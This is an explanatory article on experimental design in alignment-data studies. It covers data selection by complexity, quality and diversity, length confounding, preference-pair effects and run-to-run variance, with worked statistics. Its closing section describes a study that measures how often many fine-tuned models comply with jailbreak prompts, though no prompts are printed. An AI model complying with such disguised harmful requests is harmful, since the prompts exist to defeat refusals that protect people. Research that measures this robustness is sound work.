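# Experimental design in studies of which training data aligns language models

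## What alignment-data studies compare, and the statistics they need

An alignment-data study is an experiment on the examples used to turn a language model into an assistant. Researchers train copies of one model on different sets of examples, score the resulting models, and attribute the difference in scores to some property of the better set, such as harder requests or better-written answers. Developers use these findings to decide which data to collect and which to discard. A finding's reliability depends on how many models the researchers trained, how they scored them, and what else changed along with the property of interest. Statisticians have studied these problems for about a century in the field of experimental design.

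### From pretrained model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions usually follow one another in its training text.

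Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, changes this behaviour. Developers continue training the model on example requests with good responses, and each step raises the probability of the example response. Preference training usually comes next. It uses preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model that predicts which response people would prefer, then train the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model without a reward model, to give the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one. *WildTrace* (2026) describes instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual components of current training.

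*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, the best-known early case. OpenAI's contractors supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for 33,000. They later preferred the answers of a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Data sets have since grown. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) lists about 2.27 million instruction examples and 200,000 preference pairs for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the open Olmo 3 family.

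A model may not need so many examples. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Similarly, *LIMA* (2023) hypothesized that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, and the LIMA team assembled a set of 1,000.

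Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared versions of Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, tuned on different amounts of data. Whether 3,000 selected conversations were enough depended on the test. On a test of open-ended answers, the model tuned on them scored 5.95 out of 10, compared with 6.00 for the model tuned on the full data, which held about 77 times as many tokens, and 2.74 for the pretrained model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, the model tuned on the small set scored 37.3% and the one tuned on the full set scored 47.1%.

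How developers use an example also matters. When Ettinger and colleagues further instruction-tuned their already tuned Olmo model on responses from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, it got worse. Responses from Qwen3 32B did help when they were used as the chosen responses in preference pairs, with rejected responses from a far weaker model.

### Complexity, quality and diversity

Most proposals about what makes an example useful refer to one of three properties. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), known as DEITA, illustrates the first two.

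*Complexity* is a property of the request. "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals" is simple, and a version that specifies the kind of animal and asks for personal reminiscences is more complex. *Quality* is a property of the response. ChatGPT, which rated the responses for DEITA, scored answers to a request for a book about a 1940s political movement higher when they described the book's contents than when they gave only its title. The top-rated answer was also the longest, so quality in this sense is hard to separate from length. *Diversity* is a property of the whole set. A thousand requests spread over letters, computer code and arithmetic make a more diverse training set than a thousand birthday wishes, however good the wishes are.

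Researchers disagree on how much each property matters. Liu and colleagues hypothesized that the best data score high on all three. Han and Huang (2026) found in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* that harder examples tended to help a model less with related requests. When Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied published selection methods to very large data sets in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, hardly any clearly beat choosing examples at random. These disagreements may partly reflect real differences between the models and data used, and partly chance. The usual experimental design makes it hard to tell which.

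### The standard experiment

The researchers first assemble a *pool* of perhaps 100,000 or 300,000 examples, often by merging public data sets. They then apply a *selection method*, a rule that picks a subset of the pool. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) surveys the available rules. Some use a language model to grade each example, some compute how difficult the example is for the model in training, and others estimate how much it would influence performance on a target task. The subset has a fixed size, the *budget*, so that no method does better merely by using more data. DEITA's controlled comparisons used 6,000 examples.

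The researchers next train a pretrained model on the subset, using the same settings for every method. Each training is a *run*. A number called the *seed* fixes the run's random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a run with a new seed produces a slightly different model. The trained model answers the questions in a *benchmark*, a *judge* (usually another language model) grades the answers, and the average grade is the method's *score*. A selection method counts as a success if it scores higher than random selection.

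MT-Bench, introduced by Zheng and colleagues, is one of two benchmarks that recur throughout this literature. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up, so a model gives 160 answers. GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10, and the model's score is the mean. A gap of 0.3 between two models is therefore a total difference of 48 points across 160 answers. In direct comparisons without ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

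AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, the judge sees the model's answer beside that of a fixed baseline model and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the *win rate*, and a model compared with itself gets 50%. The original version rewarded length heavily. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. Their correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then sets the length term to zero. With this correction, the win rates were 41.9% for the concise prompt and 51.6% for the detailed one.

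### What the score should estimate

A claim such as "complex examples align models better" is about a *data recipe*, the full specification of a training set: its sources, filters, mixture and size. It ought to hold for the next team that trains on the recipe and for questions outside the benchmark. Let Y(r, s, q, j) be the grade that a judge gives, on grading pass j, to the answer to question q by a model trained on recipe r with seed s. The quantity of interest is the expected score

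μ(r) = E[ Y(r, s, q, j) ],

where E stands for the average over new seeds, new questions of the same kind and repeated passes by the judge. Recipe B is better than recipe A if μ(B) − μ(A) is positive. Averaging removes a judge's random errors. It does nothing about a constant bias, such as a taste for long answers, which stays in μ however many times the judge grades.

A study with one run per recipe observes something else:

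observed score = μ(r) + luck of the run + luck of the questions + luck of the judging.

Liu and colleagues define the best selection method as the one that maximises Q, the model's performance after tuning on the chosen subset. Their formula gives each subset a single Q, with no average over runs. This is the usual practice, and it assumes that performance doesn't vary randomly between runs.

The omission does no harm to somebody who wants to use a particular released model, because the luck of its training run is built into the checkpoint (the saved model). Another laboratory that copies the recipe will get a different result by chance. Released checkpoints are also seldom typical of their recipe, because developers choose them. For Olmo's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates at the instruction-tuning stage, picked candidates by their benchmark scores, questioned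 the candidates informally, and merged two checkpoints into one. The resulting model's score describes that model fairly but probably overstates how well an ordinary run on the same data would do.

### Six runs, worked through

Suppose a team trains three models on recipe A and three on recipe B, then scores all six on a ten-point benchmark.

| Recipe | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
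|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 0.17 |
| B | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 0.30 |

The *standard deviation* measures how far single runs typically fall from their mean. For A the deviations are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.06. Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives the variance, 0.03, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.17. If both recipes have the same true spread, the best estimate of it is the square root of the average of their variances (0.03 and 0.09), which is about 0.24. This shared spread is the *run-to-run variation*, σ. It differs from the spread between repeated evaluations of one finished model, which Ettinger and colleagues measured by evaluating 14 models three times each. They found an average standard deviation of 1.24 percentage points on AlpacaEval and 0.22 on MMLU.

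The *standard error* is the standard deviation of an estimate. For each recipe's mean, it equals σ divided by the square root of the number of runs, or about 0.14. Both means are uncertain, so the standard error of their difference is larger, at √(0.14² + 0.14²), or 0.20. More benchmark questions would make each model's score more precise, but the team would still have only three runs of each recipe.

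B leads by 0.3. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. With so few runs, the interval extends 2.78 standard errors to either side of the estimate (with many runs, 1.96 would do), from −0.26 to 0.86. The data are compatible with B being much better or somewhat worse. A published interval reflects only what varied in the study. Ouyang and colleagues report that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. That interval applies to those two trained models, and a second training run on the same data could produce a result outside it.

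The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two recipes had the same expected score. Here it is 0.21, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. This does not mean there is a 21% chance that the recipes have equal expected scores.

*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If B's true advantage were 0.3 and σ were 0.24, an experiment with three runs of each recipe would reach p < 0.05 about one time in five. A null result from such an experiment is very weak evidence against an advantage of that size. The number of runs needed for higher power depends on σ and the size of the effect.

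If the team had trained each recipe only once, it would have seen one of nine possible pairings of these runs. B leads in seven of them, by as much as 0.8, and A leads in the other two by 0.1.

### Fisher's fields and the two-by-two table

Agricultural researchers faced the same problem much earlier. Soil differs from plot to plot, so when one fertiliser gives a better harvest than another, the soil may be the cause. In the 1920s, Ronald Fisher, a statistician at the Rothamsted experimental station in England, addressed this by giving every treatment several plots, assigning treatments to plots at random, and comparing the difference between treatments with the spread among plots that had received the same one. In an alignment-data study, the data recipe corresponds to the fertiliser and the training run to the plot.

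Fisher also rejected the rule that a good experiment changes one thing at a time. In a 1926 paper and in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), he argued for *factorial designs*, which test treatments in combination. A *factor* is a property that the experimenter sets, and its *levels* are the values it takes. In a factorial design, every plot provides information about every factor, and the experiment can show whether one factor's effect depends on the level of another.

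An invented example with two data factors shows why that matters. The factors are a filter that keeps only the best-written responses and a step that removes near-duplicates from the pool. The entries are expected scores, without noise.

| | Duplicates kept | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| **No quality filter** | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| **Quality filter** | 6.0 | 6.8 |

The filter produces no gain when the pool contains duplicates, perhaps because it fills the budget with copies of a few polished answers. It produces a gain of 0.6 once the duplicates are removed. The filter's *main effect*, its effect averaged over the levels of the other factor, is 0.3. The *interaction*, the amount by which the filter's effect changes when the other factor changes, is 0.6.

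A *one-factor-at-a-time design* starts from the upper-left cell and changes each factor separately. A team using it would measure a gain of 0.2 from removing duplicates and none from the filter, so it would drop the filter and never train the model that scores 6.8. A second team, whose pool contained no duplicates, would measure a gain of 0.6 from the same filter, and the two papers would contradict each other even though both teams had measured correctly.

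## How studies vary complexity, quality and diversity one at a time

DEITA consists of three experiments that each vary one factor, and a final recipe that combines their results. Liu and colleagues released it in December 2023, and later studies still follow its plan, although the models they trained are now obsolete. Comparing top-ranked examples with a random selection isolates a property only if selecting by rank doesn't change the data in other ways.

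### Scoring complexity and quality

Ranking 300,000 examples by complexity requires a score for each one. The simplest method is to ask a language model to grade each request separately, but such grades bunch together. ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) gave 8 out of 10 to a request for a birthday wish for an animal lover, and 8, 7 and 8 to three increasingly elaborate versions of it. When it ranked versions side by side, it scored the same four requests 1, 2, 4 and 6.

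Liu and colleagues built a scoring method on this observation and named it Evol Complexity. It has four steps:

1. The team drew 2,000 examples at random from Alpaca, an early public set of instruction data.
2. ChatGPT rewrote each request five times in succession, making it harder each time by adding constraints, deepening the question, making it more specific or requiring more steps of reasoning. This gave six versions of every request.
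3. ChatGPT received all six versions in one prompt, then ranked and scored them.
4. The team trained LLaMA-1 7B, a small model from Meta, to predict the score from the text of the request.

The small model can then score the whole pool without further calls to ChatGPT. Evol Quality applies the same procedure to responses. ChatGPT rewrites a response five times to make it more helpful, relevant, deep, creative or detailed, and a second small model learns to predict the resulting scores from the request and response together.

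The complexity scores reflect more than difficulty. The birthday request grew from 9 words to 76 over the versions that Liu and colleagues print. Its score doubled from 2 to 4 at a step that did little except replace plain words with ones like "fauna" and "felicitations". A conversation's score is the sum of its turns' scores, so four easy requests that score 2 each add up to 8, more than any single request in the birthday example. The top of the complexity ranking therefore probably contains many long conversations, which also give the model more text to train on.

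### Filtering for diversity and combining the scores

Diversity is a property of the whole set, so DEITA goes through the pool and compares each example with those already accepted. It represents every example as an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed by a language model (here LLaMA-1 13B) so that similar texts get similar lists. It skips an example if its embedding is too close to that of the nearest accepted example. The cut-off is a cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Liu and colleagues print the rule as a distance that must stay below 0.9, but the procedure makes sense only if the number is a similarity.

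This study measures diversity by how spread out the data is according to one particular embedding model, so the choice of model affects the result. With LLaMA-1 embeddings, the filter outperformed the baseline at cut-offs between 0.8 and 0.9, but with E5-Large-V2, a model built to embed sentences, performance fell sharply when the cut-off changed.

The final recipe multiplies each example's complexity score by its quality score and sorts the pool by the product. It then selects examples from the top down, using the diversity filter to skip near-copies, until it has 6,000. The team trained LLaMA-1 13B on these examples for six passes. The table gives MT-Bench scores for models trained on data from a pool of about 300,000 examples from ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM, which were among the best public sources at the time.

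| Property | Selection rule | MT-Bench | Difference from random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 5.84 | |
| Complexity | Longest requests | 5.89 | +0.05 |
| Complexity | Highest perplexity | 4.06 | −1.78 |
| Complexity | Highest IFD | 5.91 | +0.07 |
| Complexity | Most tags | 6.18 | +0.34 |
| Complexity | Evol Complexity | 6.27 | +0.43 |
| Quality | Longest responses | 5.94 | +0.10 |
| Quality | Evol Quality | 6.19 | +0.35 |
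| None | Random, restricted pool | 5.82 | |
| Diversity | New tags, restricted pool | 6.10 | +0.28 |
| Diversity | Embedding filter, restricted pool | 6.17 | +0.35 |
| All three | DEITA | 6.46 | +0.62 |

The diversity experiment has its own random baseline because Liu and colleagues ran it on a restricted pool. They kept only examples whose combined complexity and quality score was close to the average, so that a more diverse selection would not also score higher. This is a sensible control, which the other two experiments lack. The filtered set may still score slightly higher than the random one, because the filter examines examples from the highest score down. If the team kept that order in this experiment, the filtered set came from the upper end of the narrow band, while the random set came from all of it.

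Each entry in the table is a single score, reported without run-to-run error. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of √2 × σ, so a gap of 0.35 exceeds 1.96 standard errors only if σ is below 0.13. Ranking complexity (6.27) above quality (6.19) by the same test requires σ below 0.03. The two random baselines come from different pools, so the 0.02 difference between them doesn't reliably estimate σ. Testing whether the three separate gains add up would require also training on data selected for pairs of properties.

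Some competing rules need a ChatGPT call for every example, so the team tested them on a random 50,000 examples from the pool, which complicates the comparison. Direct grading by ChatGPT scored 5.16 for complexity and 5.61 for quality, both worse than random selection. But on the same 50,000 examples, Evol Complexity scored 5.73 and Evol Quality 5.85, no better than random selection from the full pool. Selecting 6,000 examples takes the top 12% of the smaller pool but the top 2% of the full one. The scores may help only when selection is as strict as the top 2%, though chance could also produce this pattern.

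### LIMA's three comparisons

*LIMA*, published seven months before DEITA, tested quality, diversity and quantity by comparing sources of data rather than scoring each example. For each source, it trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 2,000 examples, sampled five responses to every test prompt, and had ChatGPT grade them for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

| Training data | Intended contrast | Mean grade |
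|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, filtered | Diverse requests, high quality | 3.83 |
| Stack Exchange, unfiltered | Diverse requests, mixed quality | 3.33 |
| wikiHow | Uniform requests, high quality | 3.49 |

This evidence suggests that higher quality raised the grade by 0.50 points and greater diversity raised it by 0.34. To test quantity, the team drew sets of 2,000 to 32,000 examples from filtered Stack Exchange, and the grade stayed flat across that range.

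For the main LIMA set, the quality filter discarded answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. It also favoured popular questions and required a strongly positive vote on the answer. The unfiltered set had neither the quality rules nor the stylistic ones. Because the filter rejects a correct two-sentence answer but can accept a mediocre long one, the 0.50 is the combined effect of selecting for several properties, including length, tone and popularity.

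The diversity comparison has the same weakness, and LIMA acknowledges that the two sources may differ in other ways. In the main LIMA set, wikiHow articles averaged 1,811 tokens and Stack Exchange answers about 525. Training cut texts off at 2,048 tokens, so a fair number of wikiHow articles probably lost their endings. A model trained on them could do worse because every request began with "how to", or because its examples were too long and sometimes stopped mid-article.

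LIMA's quantity comparison is cleaner, since every set came from the same filtered source. In DEITA, Liu and colleagues found that 3,000 selected examples did about as well as the whole pool, and that performance rose and then fell as they selected more. This result is harder to interpret because selecting more examples means including lower-ranked ones, so the average score falls as the number grows. LIMA's scores stayed flat as the data grew, but they measure only ChatGPT's opinion of open-ended answers. On MMLU, more data did help the Vicuna models that Zheng and colleagues compared.

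LIMA reports 95% confidence intervals, which DEITA does not, but these intervals, like the one for InstructGPT, leave out variation between training runs. A footnote in LIMA suggests that this variation was not negligible. It says that the 7-billion-parameter model could be tuned with 1,000 examples, but that using at least 2,000 "improved stability".

### What else a selection rule changes

Several common rules use the *loss* of a response, which measures how badly the model predicts it. For a request x and a response y of T tokens, the average loss is

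L(y | x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given everything before it. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of this average. A high value means that the response surprised the model, which researchers take as a sign of a difficult example.

In DEITA, training on the examples with the highest perplexity gave by far the worst score in the table, 4.06. Liu and colleagues found that this rule had picked mostly very short responses. This is probably because the opening of a response is usually its least predictable part, as later tokens follow from earlier ones. Suppose the first token has a loss of 4 and each later token a loss of 1. A one-token answer then has an average loss of 4 and a perplexity of 55, while a 100-token answer has an average loss of 1.03 and a perplexity of 2.8. The rule would rank one-token answers first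 even if they were trivial, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether difficult examples help.

*Instruction-following difficulty* (IFD) tries to remove the part of the loss that has nothing to do with the request. It divides the loss of the response given the request by the loss of the same response without it:

IFD = L(y | x) / L(y).

If a response has a loss of 2.0 on its own and 1.2 after the request, its IFD is 0.6, which means the request helped the model predict the response. A value near 1 means the request hardly helped, and users of the metric count such examples as hard. But a request can also fail to help because it is brief. "Write a story" narrows down the response much less than a paragraph of instructions about characters and plot, so selecting for high IFD tends to favor short requests.

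Selecting responses by their total cross-entropy, another name for the loss, tends to favour long ones because every token adds to the total. A rule can therefore favour long or short responses depending on whether it uses this sum or the average, which divides the sum by the number of tokens, T.

In the InsTag method, a language model tags each request with its topics and intentions. InsTag uses the number of tags as a measure of complexity, and its diversity rule accepts an example only if it adds a tag that the selected set lacks. Longer requests have room for more topics, so selecting by tag count also tends to favor longer requests. But in DEITA, choosing the longest requests gained only 0.05 over random selection, compared with 0.34 for choosing those with the most tags. If these single runs are typical, tag counts capture something that length does not.

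### Confounding by length

A *confounder* is a variable that changes along with the factor under study and also affects the outcome. Response length is the most common one in this literature. Selecting data for quality, detail or difficulty usually changes length too. Longer responses contain more tokens for the model to learn from, and training on them makes its answers longer, which many judges prefer.

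If the two effects add, then

observed gain = effect of the property + (effect per token × change in mean length).

Suppose a quality rule raises the benchmark score by 0.30 and also lengthens the average response from 200 to 350 tokens. If every 100 additional tokens raise the score by 0.15 regardless of quality, length accounts for 0.225 of the gain and quality for 0.075. Running more seeds would make the estimate of the total gain more precise, but it would not separate the effects of length and quality, because the rule changes both in every run.

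In DEITA, selecting the longest responses gained 0.10 over random selection, while selecting by Evol Quality gained 0.35. This suggests that the quality scorer does more than find long responses. The test is rough because the very longest responses in a pool may be rambling or repetitive while moderately long ones are useful. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring responses of equal length would be a better test.

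Equalising length is not always right either, because harder requests often need longer answers. If complex examples help partly because their answers work through more steps, a comparison at equal length removes part of the benefit a developer would get in practice. A length-matched comparison estimates the effect of complexity apart from length, while an unmatched one estimates the total effect of switching to complex data.

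A researcher also has to decide whether to equalise the number of examples or the number of response tokens. Suppose the average response has 400 tokens in one recipe and 200 in the other. With 6,000 examples each, the first recipe supplies 2.4 million response tokens and the second 1.2 million. Cutting the first recipe to 3,000 examples equalises the tokens but halves its number of different requests, which reduces its diversity.

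### Equal tokens and graded diversity

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, matched recipes by token count. They sorted a data set by one metric, split the ranking into low, middle and high bins with about a third of the tokens each, and trained a separate model on each bin. They did this for four metrics, two data sets (Natural Instructions and FLAN) and two base models, for a total of 48 runs, all with the same seed.

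The metrics were total example length, the rarity of words in the response, the similarity in meaning between prompt and response, and the *response ratio*, which is the number of response tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens. The response ratio was the most consistent predictor of low perplexity on validation data (examples held back from training). The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, graded answers to 100 validation examples at each checkpoint. Its scores separated the bins much less clearly, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals.

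When examples were grouped by similarity in meaning, the most similar bin did best on Natural Instructions, but the middle bin did best on FLAN. Necula and colleagues found that in both datasets, the best bin also held the largest share of the examples with high response ratios (48.7% in Natural Instructions and 49.2% in FLAN).

They then did 24 more runs. When they removed the high-ratio examples from FLAN and sorted the rest by similarity again, the middle bin lost its advantage. When they removed the most similar examples and sorted the rest by response ratio, the results barely changed. This directly tests for a confounder, which few selection studies attempt to do.

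The bins hold equal numbers of *total* tokens, but the model learns mainly from response tokens, and the bins differ greatly in how many of those they contain. In the high-ratio bin of FLAN, the median prompt had 44 tokens and the median answer 24.5. In the other two bins, the median prompt had 113.5 tokens and the median answer 3. Judging by these medians, answers make up more than a third of the tokens in the high bin and about 3% in the others, so the high bin supplies perhaps ten times as many answer tokens. The tasks also differ. In high-ratio examples the model has to write a restaurant review, while in low-ratio examples it is given a review and has to answer with the single word "positive". Necula and colleagues conclude that "answer-dense supervision matters", which fits the evidence. It remains open whether response ratio would predict anything if the bins held equal numbers of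 answer tokens.

Another improvement is to vary diversity in steps. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built series of data sets of fixed size, usually seven per series, ranging from the least to the most diverse selection a rule could produce. They drew on 117,000 requests and had one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, write new responses to all of them so that response quality would vary less. They defined diversity by topics, tags or tokens of medium frequency, and applied each definition to either the requests or the responses. Nemotron also judged the trained models against one trained on 10,000 random examples, on a scale where 50 means equal.

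The table shows the change in score from minimum to maximum diversity, based on the straight lines Li and colleagues fitted to the runs with 10,000 examples.

| Diversity of | In requests | In responses |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | +2.4 | +0.7 |
| Tags | +4.9 | +3.6 |
| Tokens | −5.5 | +5.4 |

More varied tokens improved the model when they were in the responses but made it worse when they were in the requests. Whether diversity helps or hurts depends on how a study defines it, so two studies of diversity can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

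Testing seven levels does not give much more precision than testing two. If each run's result has standard deviation σ, a line through seven evenly spaced runs estimates the change from minimum to maximum with a standard error of 1.13σ, compared with 1.41σ for one run at each end. Six runs, three at each end, would reduce it to 0.82σ. But the intermediate levels show the shape of the relationship, and the scatter of the points around the line gives a rough estimate of σ without repeated runs.

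Of the statistics that Li and colleagues computed for their data sets of 10,000 examples, average response length had the highest correlation with the model's score, at 0.73. They therefore built another series that varied token diversity in responses while keeping the average response near 500 tokens at every level. The score still rose with diversity. This is much better evidence for an effect of diversity than a single comparison between a filtered and a random set, although it covers only one of the six definitions.

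### Chosen quality, rejected quality and the gap

In preference data, experimenters cannot vary the quality of the chosen response (c), the quality of the rejected response (r) and the gap between them (g) one at a time, however carefully they select the data. Researchers discuss these as three separate properties, but g = c − r, so any two determine the third. Improving the chosen responses widens the gap unless the rejected responses improve by the same amount.

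Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied these quantities systematically. They used DPO to train an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B on 41,633 requests from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. A separate reward model scored the five responses to each request and sorted them from best to worst. The table shows their figures and adds the gaps. The last column is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three seeds. The win rate before DPO was 12.7%.

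| Chosen / rejected | c | r | g | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 7.61 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 3.97 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 3.25 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 2.29 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 5.32 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 4.36 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 3.64 | 25.8 |

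With the rejected response fixed at "worst", raising the chosen response from "low" to "best" added 10.7 points, or about 2.7 for each unit of reward. With the chosen response fixed at "best", lowering the rejected one from "high" to "worst" added 2.9 points, about 0.5 per unit. If the relationship is roughly linear, the same results fit three equations equally well:

win rate = constant + 2.7c − 0.5r
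win rate = constant + 2.2c + 0.5g
win rate = constant + 2.2r + 2.7g

A team will measure an effect of 2.7 points per unit of gap if it widens the gap by improving the chosen responses, but 0.5 if it does so by worsening the rejected ones. This may help explain why, as Pan and colleagues describe, some earlier studies favoured large gaps and others moderate ones. In the last equation, *better* rejected responses even have a positive effect, because at a constant gap they come with better chosen responses.

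Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, and the table supports this. "Best / low" and "low / worst" have similar gaps, but their win rates are 34.5% and 25.8%. Their further experiments also support the conclusion. In one comparison, which they list as showing the effect of the gap at constant chosen quality, a large-gap data set scored 33.0% and a small-gap data set 28.4%. But the chosen responses were not quite equal in quality, with mean rewards of −2.98 and −3.56. A third data set, which combined the chosen responses of the first with the rejected responses of the second, scored 31.6%. Changing only the rejected responses therefore accounted for 1.4 of the 4.6 points of difference, and changing only the chosen responses accounted for the other 3.2.

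They somewhat understate the importance of the rejected responses. They report no steady trend when these vary, but on UltraFeedback the scores on AlpacaEval, MMLU and IFEval (which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions) rose at every step as the rejected responses got worse. Their smaller data set, Open Assistant 2, showed no such pattern. They report averages over three seeds without any measure of spread, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are real.

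Theory gives some reason to expect the asymmetry. Assuming that chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, Pan and colleagues show that the best possible DPO model gives a response y to a request x a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β).

Here π_ref is the model before DPO, π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and β is a setting that limits how far the model moves from π_ref. Where chosen responses almost never occur, the fraction is close to zero whatever kind of bad response the rejected set contains, so replacing one kind with another changes little. The rejected set matters more when it overlaps with the chosen set, because the model can learn almost nothing from DPO when the two distributions are similar.

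A further test compared DPO, using rejected responses that the model generated as it trained, with instruction tuning on the chosen responses alone. The win rates on UltraFeedback were 37.6% and 35.8%, so most of the benefit came from imitating good responses. This will not hold for every model. The Olmo model of Ettinger and colleagues benefited from a stronger model's responses only when they were part of preference pairs.

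Pan and colleagues neither control for response length nor report it by tier, and they pooled responses from several models, so higher-tier responses may also be longer or come from different models. AlpacaEval's length correction adjusts for the length of the trained model's answers but does not balance length across the training data.

The labels "chosen" and "rejected" are unreliable in public data. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five open preference data sets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the scores matched the labelled order for only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the mismatch must be the reward model's error, but a study that trusts the labels may be training on many pairs whose quality gap is close to zero or negative. Pan and colleagues avoided this by sorting the responses again with a single reward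 model, which meant defining quality as whatever that model rewards. Djuhera and colleagues also found that the reward of a response was strongly correlated with the quality of its prompt, so a filter that keeps only highly rewarded responses will also tend to keep the better prompts.

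## How much results change when the same recipe is trained again

The gaps between selection methods in DEITA are convincing only if the run-to-run variation, σ, is small. A study with one run per method cannot measure σ, but other researchers have measured it by training the same recipe repeatedly. In several of their experiments, σ was about as large as the differences between data recipes, or larger.

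### Where the variation comes from

Two models trained on the same recipe can differ for at least five reasons:

- If the recipe samples its examples from a larger pool, each run may train on a different subset.
- The examples arrive in a different order. The model updates its weights after every batch, so what it learns from one batch depends on the batches before it.
- Some weights start at random values. In pretraining, nearly all of them do. Instruction tuning starts from the pretrained weights, but LoRA, a cheap method that trains small added matrices in place of the full model, gives half of those matrices random starting values.
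- Graphics processors (GPUs) round their results, and the rounding can differ between two executions of the same program.
- The base model, meaning the pretrained model from which fine-tuning starts, is itself the product of one pretraining run. Another run on the same text would have produced a different base model.

A seed controls only some of these sources of variation, and which ones depends on the study. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026), the seed determined which examples the run drew from a pool, their order, the starting values of new weights, and dropout (the random switching-off of parts of the network during training). In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuning seed determined only the order of the examples. No fine-tuning seed can change the pretraining run, so a σ measured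 by repeating the fine-tuning doesn't include variation from pretraining.

A seed can control different things even within one study. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) trained search models for mathematics problems on two data sets, with eight seeds each and 6,145 examples per run. One set held exactly 6,145 examples, so all its runs used the same data. The other held 13,747, and each seed drew a different sample of 6,145. The standard deviations on the main test were similar, at 0.85 and 0.79 points, but Habibullah and colleagues point out that they measure different things, since only the second includes variation from which examples were drawn.

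Whether to keep the training data fixed across seeds depends on the claim. A team evaluating one particular file of examples should use that same file for every seed. A random baseline in a selection study represents all the subsets that could have been drawn at random, so it needs several draws, such as the five that Xia and colleagues made. Training five times on a single random subset doesn't show whether that subset was unusually good.

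### Twenty-five recipes and 150 models

Chang and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. They asked whether the same jailbreaks would work on two models with the same training data. Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse it will comply.

Chang and colleagues began with DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes that differ in their sources, filtering and mixing. For each recipe, DataDecide includes three pretraining runs at 1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each of these 75 base models twice, with different seeds, on the same 866,138 instruction examples and 378,301 preference pairs. They then sampled 20 responses from each of the 150 resulting models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and a judge model called WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or not. A model's score is the percentage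 of its responses that were not refusals.

The design is *nested*: every base model belongs to one recipe, and every fine-tuned model belongs to one base model. This makes it possible to split a score into parts:

score = overall mean + recipe effect + base-model effect + fine-tuning effect + sampling error.

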